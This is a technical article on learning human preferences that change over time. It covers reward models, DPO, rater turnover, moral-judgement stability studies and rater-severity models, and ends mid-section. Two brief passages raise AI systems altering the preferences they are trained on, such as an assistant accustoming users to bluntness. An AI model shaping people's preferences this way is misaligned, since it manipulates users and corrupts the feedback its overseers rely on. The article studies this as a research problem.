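# Learning Human Values That Change Over Time: Non-Stationary Reward and Preference Learning

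## How machines learn preferences, and what goes wrong when preferences change

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, no program checks whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers collect human judgements of such letters and train a model to predict them. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage in the training of language models that became famous with ChatGPT. Recommender systems similarly learn from clicks.

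Most of these methods assume that preferences are stationary, meaning that the probability of a given choice does not change over time. Research on non-stationary preference learning covers what to do when that assumption fails.

### From choices to scores

Machines learn preferences from preference comparisons, each of which records that a person chose one of two options. Suppose a user tells an assistant about a plan to leave a steady job and open a café, and asks for an opinion. One answer bluntly states that the plan will probably lose money and gives reasons. The other is more cautious. It calls the idea interesting, lists some things to think about and suggests talking to an accountant. A rater, often a paid contractor, reads both and picks one. The resulting dataset entry contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

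Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some interfaces ask for more detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two before training.

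Raters disagree with each other, and one rater may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a useful model has to predict probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each option a score $r$ and passing the difference between two scores through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

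Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula from a model of how a person chooses. The person perceives each option's score plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the logistic formula exactly. The scores in this model are fixed, so if the person answers the same question differently on different days, only the disturbances can account for the difference.

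A reward model is a neural network that supplies the scores. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the network until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

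A network that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on the comparison. The loss falls to 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 2. Training on a comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's. The strength of this push equals the probability that the network currently gives to the opposite choice, so it is greatest for the choices the network rated least likely.

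Once the reward model is trained, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data.

### Training the language model directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting language model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The policy (the rule by which the model produces answers) that best trades reward against penalty has a known form:

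$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which no one can compute in practice. But the equation also works backwards: solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves

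$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

Each training step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The reward is still there, implicit in the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old model's. DPO therefore still relies on every assumption in the Bradley-Terry model.

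### Where time is missing

Neither loss takes account of when a comparison was made. Each is an average over entries made of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so a comparison from three years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume a "static dataset of comparisons" drawn from a single preference distribution. The loss in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tutorial has the same form. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 paper on unstable moral judgements, groups RLHF and DPO together because both assume that preferences are stable.

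In the café example, suppose that 40 per cent of raters choose the blunt answer at the start of a year and 60 per cent choose it at the end. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share $p$ into a score difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The blunt answer's score minus the cautious answer's is therefore $\log(0.40/0.60)$, about −0.41, at the start and about +0.41 at the end.

A developer has 1,000 comparisons from each date and fits one reward model to all of them. Raters chose the blunt answer 400 times at one date and 600 times at the other, so the pooled data contain 1,000 choices of each answer, and the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. This implies that the raters are indifferent, although they favored the cautious answer at one date and the blunt answer at the other.

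If the model starts at the correct current value, +0.41, the pushes described earlier balance for the 1,000 new comparisons. The 600 blunt choices push up with a force of 0.4 each and the 400 cautious ones push down with a force of 0.6 each, so both sides total 240. In the old comparisons, 400 blunt choices push up with a total force of 160 and 600 cautious ones push down with 360. This imbalance pulls the model away from the correct value until it reaches zero.

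The developer would have trouble noticing. The static model's average loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model using the correct difference for each date would reach 0.673. A crowd that had been indifferent all year could have produced the same 2,000 entries, and without dates no analysis could distinguish the two histories.

The next stage of training magnifies this small score difference of 0.41. Suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the best policy then yields the following.

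| Data used for the fit | Share choosing blunt | Score difference | How often the trained model is blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year only | 0.40 | −0.41 | 2% |
| End of the year only | 0.60 | +0.41 | 98% |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters old, one quarter new | 0.45 | −0.20 | 12% |

The last row is probably more realistic for a developer with a large archive. Most current raters want the blunt answer, but the trained model gives the cautious one almost nine times in ten.

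Pooling old and new comparisons does reduce sampling error, and if preferences have not changed, discarding the old ones wastes useful data. In the example, though, pooling cuts the standard error of the estimated share from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.1 but introduces a bias of 10 points.

Old data is also hard to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues recommend reusing public preference datasets where possible because new ones are expensive. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the longer a collection runs, the more likely it is to contain conflicting preferences. Their method records when each comparison was made and gives older comparisons less weight. However, they simulated the preference drift in their experiments, for instance by switching from one reward model to another while labelling the data. Their results therefore bear on how much harm drift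 would do, but not on how much drift real datasets contain.

### A change that looks like a mistake

Son and colleagues write that in a static model, changes in preference "appear as label noise", that is, as raters' errors. Developers have good reasons to clean up noise, and may remove real changes in preference along with it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and of about 73 per cent among OpenAI's labellers. With that much ordinary disagreement, a run of contrary answers does not stand out as a sign that preferences have changed.

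Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models tended to score the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on that very label. The researchers treated the labels of the lowest fifth as incorrect and flipped them, and a reward model trained on the flipped pairs did better on held-out data. GPT-4's judgments on a separate validation set supported treating low-scoring labels as wrong. It agreed with the original label on 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest averages and on only 16 per cent of the 500 with the lowest.

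The diagnosis of error is therefore plausible for that dataset. But the procedure has no access to dates, so it could also treat a change in preferences as error, an inference that goes beyond Wang and colleagues' findings. In the last row of the table, the old comparisons outnumber the new ones, and the fitted model favours the cautious answer. Every choice of the blunt answer, including the majority of this year's choices, then counts as "incorrect". If those pairs fell into the lowest fifth, the cleaning step would relabel them as votes for the cautious answer and erase the change. GPT-4 might not be a reliable check in such a case, because its judgements also reflect data collected up to some date.

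Two recent papers attribute the problem to how developers collect feedback. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) disputes the assumption that people can judge an answer on the spot, apart from how they will use it. The café owner might judge the cautious answer quite differently after a year of losses, and a comparison made in the first minute cannot reflect that later judgment. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues against training a single reward model on everyone's choices together, when preferences are "neither homogeneous nor static". It also gives a theoretical argument that choices alone contain too little information for a model to adapt to a new person's preferences just from examples in its input, however many it gets. Adding the time the person took to answer removes this obstacle.

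### Four explanations for the same numbers

Preference drift is any change over time in how likely the same comparison is to be answered one way, whatever the cause. The rise from 0.40 to 0.60 is preference drift by definition. What caused it is a separate matter, and there are at least four candidates:

- The raters changed their values: the same people came to care more about candour and less about comfort.
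- Different people answered: many of the original raters left during the year, and their replacements had liked blunt answers all along.
- The task or the way of answering changed: new instructions told raters to reward directness, or tired raters began picking whichever answer was shorter.
- Someone influenced the answers: a group of raters coordinated its votes, or the assistant itself accustomed people to bluntness by being blunt with them all year.

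Preference data can change over time for several plausible reasons. Son and colleagues mention new information, social influence and changes in who answers. Lambert suggests that labelling many examples in a row may shift a rater's preferences. Lambert also describes data contracts of about six weeks in which the first weekly batches serve partly to calibrate the work, so the way raters answer can change within a single contract. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that AI systems can alter the preferences they are trained to satisfy.

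All four explanations produce the same entries in the dataset, 400 blunt choices in the first thousand and 600 in the second, but they seem to call for different responses. A learner may need to follow other changes besides changes in values. The new raters may resemble the assistant's users better than the old ones did, and the new instructions may correct a mistake in the old ones.

A real change of mind doesn't settle what an assistant should do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Both requests are equally real, so even if the assistant knows exactly what she wanted each time, it still has to decide which request to follow.

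## Changed minds and inconsistent answers in the same person

Someone may answer the same question differently on two dates because their values have changed. People also contradict themselves within minutes, because they have no firm view or weren't paying attention. The best evidence on how to tell these cases apart comes from studies that ask the same people to make the same moral choices several times.

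### Unsteady answers and shifting rules

The largest of these studies is *Moral Change or Noise?*, by a team at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the organ.

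Response instability means that a person gives different answers to the same comparison at different times. The team measured its opposite, response stability. For participant $i$ and a repeated comparison $S$,

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ gave their more frequent answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question, so someone who picks patient A nine times out of ten scores 0.9. The measure runs from 0.5 to 1 and ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picks A eight times and then B twice may have changed their mind, but they get the same score, 0.8, as someone whose two B answers came at random points.

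Model instability is a change between sessions in the decision rule fitted to one person's answers. For each session, the team fitted a logistic model to the participant's 60 answers. In essence, such a model gives each feature a weight and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher weighted total. The team then had the models from two sessions predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected their agreement for chance:

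$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7.

Either kind of instability can occur without the other. In one of the repeated comparisons, patient A has waited seven years and patient B only three, but B has two children and a lower risk of rejection. A participant who finds these considerations evenly balanced may answer differently each time, even if their weights have not changed. On most other comparisons, where one patient is clearly ahead, the models from different sessions will predict the same choice.

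In another repeated comparison, patient A would gain 20 years of life and has a child, while patient B would gain 10 years and has no children. A participant who decides by years gained in the first session and by dependants in the last will pick A both times, so their answer stays the same even though the rule behind it has changed.

### What the kidney study found

The team recruited 1,410 people for five sessions of about 22 minutes each, an average of 45 hours apart. Many dropped out or failed attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

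On average, participants deviated from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient. Answers were less consistent among people whose fitted rules used more features and among those who took longer to decide.

These figures resemble those of an earlier, much smaller project. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that participants changed their answers to controversial comparisons about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They did so more often when they took longer or found the decision harder. *Moral Change or Noise?* puts that project's participant pools at fewer than 50 people. Indifference may be one cause of such changes, since a person who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney has no reason to answer consistently.

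In the larger study, the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The rank correlation between time gap and model stability was −0.12 (the paper's text describes it as positive, but the figure's caption gives the correct direction). The team also split participants at the median of each stability measure, so "steady" in the table below means steadier than the typical participant.

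| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady rule | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Steady answers, unsteady rule | 49 | Began with a more complex rule, then narrowed it in the same way |
| Unsteady answers, steady rule | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unsteady on both | 153 | Used the most features, with the largest shifts in their importance |

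Unsteady people were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, on half of the pooled answers from all participants. The gap was only 5 percentage points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal models in every group. It also did slightly worse on people steady on both measures than on the two groups steady on only one. This may be because someone who consistently follows unusual priorities is easy to predict from their own choices but hard to predict with a model trained on everyone's answers.

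### How much constant randomness explains

Suppose a person whose preferences never change picks patient A over patient B with probability 0.9 each time they see the same comparison, independently of their earlier answers. They still pick B 10 per cent of the time, and two of their answers contradict each other with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18 per cent.

The two percentages describe the same behaviour, so it matters which one a study reports. If a person's probabilities stay constant, the kidney study's range of 6 to 20 per cent would mean contradictions in 11 to 32 per cent of pairs.

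Constant randomness also predicts more instability on harder comparisons, because it matters most when the options are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person deviates from their usual choice 6 per cent of the time when the patients' scores differ by 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time when they differ by 1.39. Fixed scores can therefore produce the whole range. *Moral Change or Noise?* treats the link with difficulty as evidence that instability is not just "random noise". The link rules out people being equally careless on every question, but not fixed values with a constant amount of randomness.

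The way difficulty was measured strengthens this link. The team measured it by the gap between the two patients' scores, using weights fitted to each participant's other answers. A person who answers more randomly gets smaller weights, which shrink the gap and make every comparison look harder. Their instability and the difficulty that is supposed to explain it therefore partly measure the same thing.

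The higher prediction errors are not evidence of changing values either. If someone picks A with probability 0.7, even a model given this exact probability will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The team sorted people by how consistent their answers were, and the inconsistent ones were hard to predict, but they would have been hard to predict even if their values had not changed.

### Fitting a rule to sixty answers

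Model instability concerns the rule behind the answers, but it can appear even when a person's values have not changed, because the rule's eight weights are estimated from only 60 answers. If each feature is scaled so that the difference between the two patients has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a weight in a standard logistic fit is at least about $1/\sqrt{60 \times 0.25}$, or 0.26. A weight that is really 0.5 in every session could easily be estimated as 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the next.

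Errors of this size are enough to make two sessions look different. Suppose all eight weights are 0.5 in every session, and each estimate has an independent error, typically of 0.26. If the differences between patients follow a bell curve, the models from two sessions will agree on only about 79 per cent of random comparisons. Chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, so model stability is about 0.6, even though the rule behind the answers never changed.

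The same caution applies to the group that was unsteady on both measures. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift" in this group. This isn't strong evidence that their priorities were moving, because model shift is a running total of squared changes in the importance of each feature in the model. That total can't go down, so it would also rise from session to session for a person whose priorities never moved.

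### Results that need a change over time

If a person's answers vary randomly but with fixed probabilities, models from the first and second sessions should agree no better, on average, than models from the first and fifth. The decline in agreement as the time gap grows is therefore evidence that something changed, though weak evidence. Time gaps account for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the ranks of model stability. One participant can contribute up to ten pairs of sessions, so the significance test probably overstates the certainty. The longest gaps also come only from people who kept returning, who may differ from those who left.

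The trend towards simpler rules is harder to dismiss. The team summarised each fitted rule by its entropy, which is zero when one feature decides everything and greatest when all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with steady answers (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19). People may have narrowed their attention to what mattered most, either because they were tired or because they had made up their minds. They may also have applied the same priorities more consistently, since fewer stray answers would leave less spurious weight on the minor features.

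The researchers also trained a model on one session of a participant's answers and tested it on later sessions. For people who were unsteady on both measures, the model's error rate rose significantly with the number of comparisons made since training in three of the four cases, whereas a constant level of randomness in their answers would have kept it flat.

Regressions in the paper's appendix suggest that changing values are not the main cause. The error of a model trained on the first session rises by about 4 percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later comparison, a span of four sessions. The error of a model trained on the fourth session rises by about as much within the fifth session alone, between the 10th comparison and the 60th. Fatigue or wandering attention is more likely than a change of values to explain a rise within 22 minutes.

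A direct test is possible whenever a study repeats comparisons both within and between sessions. Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be a person's probabilities of choosing A in two sessions. Two answers from session $s$ contradict each other with probability $2p_s(1-p_s)$, and likewise for session $t$. One answer from each session gives a contradiction with probability $p_s(1-p_t)+p_t(1-p_s)$. Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates from the between-session rate leaves

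$$p_s(1-p_t)+p_t(1-p_s)-\big[p_s(1-p_s)+p_t(1-p_t)\big]=(p_s-p_t)^2$$

If a person gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 in both sessions, two of their answers will contradict each other 18 per cent of the time, whether they come from the same session or different ones. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 between sessions, the contradiction rate is 42 per cent for pairs from different sessions and averages 33 per cent for pairs from the same session. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 change in probability. Subtracting the within-session rate therefore removes the effect of randomness, provided that people don't remember and repeat their earlier answers.

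Passing moods, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep, could also produce an excess. But they should add about as much inconsistency between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones, while lasting change should add more as the gap grows. Participants in the kidney study saw each repeated comparison twice per session, and the data are public, so this test is feasible, but the paper does not report it.

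### Whether changes of mind last

Another way to tell a change of mind from randomness is to ask the same question a third time. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) did this with six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each dilemma three times, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale of whether the agent should act. Between the first and second rounds, 14 per cent of judgements from 288 people crossed the midpoint of the scale. Between the second and third, 12 per cent of judgements from the 241 people still in the analysis did.

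These are rates of contradiction between pairs of answers, so they can't be compared directly with the kidney study's 6 to 20 per cent. A person who gave their usual answer with a constant probability of about 0.92 would contradict themselves in 14 per cent of pairs.

The odds of a reversal in the second interval were about five times higher if there had already been one in the first. Someone who had changed their mind for good would reverse once and then keep the new answer, whereas constant randomness would produce the observed pattern. For the person who picks A with probability 0.9, the chance that the third answer differs from the second is 50 per cent if the first two differ, but only 11 per cent if they agree. Most people who reversed were probably torn over that dilemma all along.

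In the last round, 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with others. But these people accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals. Scores on a scale of open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse a judgement. People may forget why they changed their minds, so the true share of reasoned changes could be higher. Still, a learner that treated every contradiction over a week or two as a change of mind would usually be wrong.

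That conclusion may not hold over longer periods. All of these studies ended within about two weeks, and a change too slow to show up in that time can become large over years. In the café example, a steady rise from 40 to 60 per cent over a year would amount to less than half a percentage point in the roughly eight days a participant typically took to complete the kidney study.

The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be more consistent. Paid raters of chatbot answers might be less consistent than the participants, because the kidney study kept only people who passed its attention checks and came back at least twice.

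## Changed raters, instructions and response habits

The kidney study followed the same people across sessions. But a pool of paid raters rarely stays the same for long, and the instructions they receive change too. Pooled feedback can therefore shift a lot even if no rater has changed their mind.

Suppose two groups of raters answer the café question. Members of the first group choose the blunt answer 80 per cent of the time, members of the second choose it 20 per cent of the time, and these rates never change. The first group supplies one third of the comparisons at the start of the year and two thirds at the end. The pooled shares of blunt choices are then

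$$\tfrac13(0.8)+\tfrac23(0.2)=0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac23(0.8)+\tfrac13(0.2)=0.60$$

This can happen even when the list of raters stays the same. If the developer pays per comparison and the first group works faster, that group's share of the data grows.

### Stayers, leavers and joiners

Rater turnover is a change in who supplies the feedback, as people leave the pool and others join it. A developer who records which rater made each comparison can measure how much of a shift comes from turnover. Let $s$ be the share of comparisons made by stayers, the raters who worked at both dates, and suppose this share is the same each time. If the stayers' rate of blunt choices goes from $S_0$ to $S_1$, the leavers' rate was $L$ and the joiners' rate is $J$, the pooled share changes by

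$$\Delta P = s\,(S_1-S_0) + (1-s)(J-L)$$

Suppose stayers make half the comparisons and their rate rises from 0.42 to 0.46, while leavers had a rate of 0.38 and joiners have one of 0.74. The pooled share again rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Stayers contribute 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02, of that rise, and the gap between joiners and leavers contributes 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.18, so turnover accounts for nine tenths of the drift.

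The stayers' 0.02 may not reflect a real change. With 1,000 comparisons at each date, 500 of them from stayers, the standard error of the change in the stayers' rate is about 0.03, so a rise of 0.04 in that rate could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger because one rater's answers resemble each other, so 500 answers from 25 people contain less information than 500 answers from 500 people.

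Turnover among raters doesn't rule out a change of values in the wider population. If the whole country came to prefer candour during the year, raters hired in December would share that preference, and the formula would attribute the change to turnover. The raters who stay also aren't a random sample of the original pool. For example, people who dislike bluntness might be the first to quit a job whose instructions reward it.

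The same arithmetic works for any grouping of raters. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the comparisons and has a rate $p_g$, then

$$\Delta P = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta p_g + \sum_g p_g\,\Delta w_g + \sum_g \Delta w_g\,\Delta p_g$$

where $w_g$ and $p_g$ are the starting values. The three sums are change within groups, change in composition, and an interaction that belongs to neither alone. Suppose that the first group in the opening example also moves from 0.8 to 0.9 while it grows. The pooled share then rises by 26.7 points: 3.3 from change within the group, 20 from composition and 3.3 from the interaction. In real data the last part may be small. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, a tutorial that applies this decomposition to American support for laws against interracial marriage, finds a negligible interaction throughout.

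### Turnover in public opinion

Survey researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because people also join and leave populations. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) explained that public opinion can change through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Firebaugh analyzed American attitudes to gender roles from 1972 to 1988 and found that cohort replacement and individual change had both contributed substantially. Cohort replacement contributed steadily, while individual change was erratic from one survey to the next.

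*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) is a more recent application of the method. It uses nearly 40,000 responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share who called sexual relations between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller fitted a linear regression of this answer on survey year and the respondent's birth year. They multiplied the survey-year coefficient by the 45 years between the surveys, which gave 27.2 percentage points of change within cohorts. Multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the change in respondents' average birth year gave 17.4 points from cohort replacement.

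In their results for 1973 to 1991, the share rose by only 3.5 points, but the regression attributes a gain of 4.8 points to replacement and a loss of 4.6 to change within cohorts. The two parts need not add up to the observed change because they come from a straight-line fit. A developer who watches only the pooled average of feedback could similarly miss new and old raters moving it in opposite directions.

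These surveys interview different people each time, so change within a cohort is a change in a group's average. Panel surveys return to the same people and can test whether individuals change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same adults three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

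$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta\,y_1$$

Here $\beta$ measures how predictable the third answer is, and $\phi$ measures how much of the prediction comes from the second answer. If people fluctuate around a settled view, the first two answers are equally informative and $\phi$ is 0.5. If people make lasting changes, the second answer is more informative and $\phi$ moves towards 1.

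Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. They did find some on whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer to this question between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been fluctuating, about half (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The number who changed for good is probably nearer 37, because 37 plus half of the other 220 also makes 147, but that is still under 2 per cent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most questions showed lasting change in less than 1 per cent of people, and none showed it in more than 5 per cent.

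The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change. This agrees with Kranjac and Wagmiller's finding that change within cohorts outweighed replacement after 1991. The method also misses change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the intercept $\alpha$ absorbs the movement and $\phi$ does not reflect it. Four years may also be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, says that the finding of stability conflicts with growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions.

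Even so, these surveys give developers a reason to check for turnover in the rater pool before concluding that raters have changed their values. Rater pools can turn over much faster than populations. If contracts last about six weeks, as Lambert describes, a pool could replace most of its members within a few months.

### Experience, date and recruitment

Raters who stay in the pool also gain experience, which may change their answers. This effect is hard to separate from the others, a difficulty demographers call the age-period-cohort problem. Age equals the current date minus the date of birth (*Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*), so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Likewise, a rater's experience equals the current date minus the date they joined.

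Suppose raters who joined in January choose the blunt answer 40 per cent of the time in January and 50 per cent in June. Raters who join in June start at 50 per cent. One explanation is that everyone's taste for bluntness grows by 2 points a month, inside and outside the rater pool. Another is that tastes never change, but each month on the job raises a rater's rate of choosing the blunt answer by 2 points, and each month's recruits start 2 points higher than the previous month's. Both explanations predict the same rate for every group of recruits in every month, including 62 per cent for both of these groups in December.

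More data of this kind would not help, because any pattern over time fits infinitely many combinations of age, period and cohort effects. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* stresses that the problem remains in studies that follow the same people over time, and even if researchers observe the whole population.

The sociologists Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship developed a method that uses assumptions from outside the data to narrow the range of possible values for each effect. In the example, each rater moves 2 points a month, so the monthly effects of experience and date must add up to 2 points. If the developer is confident that experience adds between 0 and 1 point a month, the effect of date, which is the general change in taste, must be between 1 and 2 points a month.

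Unlike demographers, a developer can control when people join. If a lottery decides which applicants start in January and which in June, the two groups should have the same tastes on average apart from the effect of the work, so any gap between them in June is due to experience. Abrupt events are also easier to identify than steady trends. If ratings jump in every group of recruits on the day new instructions take effect, experience is unlikely to be the cause.

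### Harsh raters and drifting standards

Educational testing has its own version of the problem. If one examiner marks more harshly than another, a pupil's grade depends on who happened to mark the essay. Testing organisations correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

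$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ the rating $k$ rather than the one just below it. The odds rise with the output's quality $\theta_n$. They fall with the difficulty $\delta_i$ of the criterion, the rater's severity $\rho_j$, and the threshold $\tau_{jk}$ that this rater sets for that step of the scale. If the only ratings are "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and every term except severity is zero, a rater of severity 0 accepts a borderline output half the time, while a rater of severity 1 accepts it 27 per cent of the time.

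Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected to compare training methods, including RLHF. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the criterion. By raw averages, the best AI system was one trained without human feedback. After the model corrected for differences between raters, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above every other system and the summaries written by people. One rater who marked harshly and kept to the middle of the scale had scored many of the summaries from one of these two systems.

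The new ranking is tentative. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, and they fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version. Scales from separate fits are comparable only if something ties their zero points together. The result still shows that the choice of raters can affect how a training method is judged.

A rater's severity does less harm to preference comparisons. If a harsh rater marks both answers down equally, the difference between their scores, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, stays the same.

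Raters can still disagree about what makes an answer good. A model for comparisons could add each rater's personal leaning towards bluntness, $b_j$, to the difference between the scores. If the two café answers are otherwise equal, raters in the group that chooses bluntness 80 per cent of the time have a leaning of +1.39, and the others have one of −1.39. A model with these terms would show no drift in the opening example, because every rater's leaning stays fixed. Estimating a leaning takes several comparisons from each rater, but twenty similar ones are enough to estimate a rate of 80 per cent with a standard error of about 9 points.

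*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model that sorts annotators into clusters with similar perspectives using only their labels of racist texts, so the groups need not be known in advance. It also estimates how much racism each annotator requires before labeling a text racist.

A rater's standards can also change over time, which testing researchers call rater drift. If severity rises from 0 to 0.5 over an afternoon, the borderline answer's chance of acceptance falls from 50 to 38 per cent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the commonly used models do not allow for drift, because they assume that a rater's severity and consistency do not depend on the order in which the work arrives. It proposes a dynamic model instead.

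Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the same tools apply to them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one many-facet Rasch model to human raters of summaries and another to AI raters. An AI rater doesn't get tired, but its supplier may replace it with a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) treats version instability as a property to audit alongside severity. In the decomposition, a new version counts as a joiner, even if it keeps the old name.

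### The same preference, a different answer

Psychologists and health researchers have a general condition for comparing answers across groups or dates. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying preference have the same probability of each answer, whichever group they belong to and whenever they respond. If $\eta$ is the preference, $Y$ the answer and $g$ the group or date, the condition is

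$$P(Y \mid \eta, g) = P(Y \mid \eta)$$

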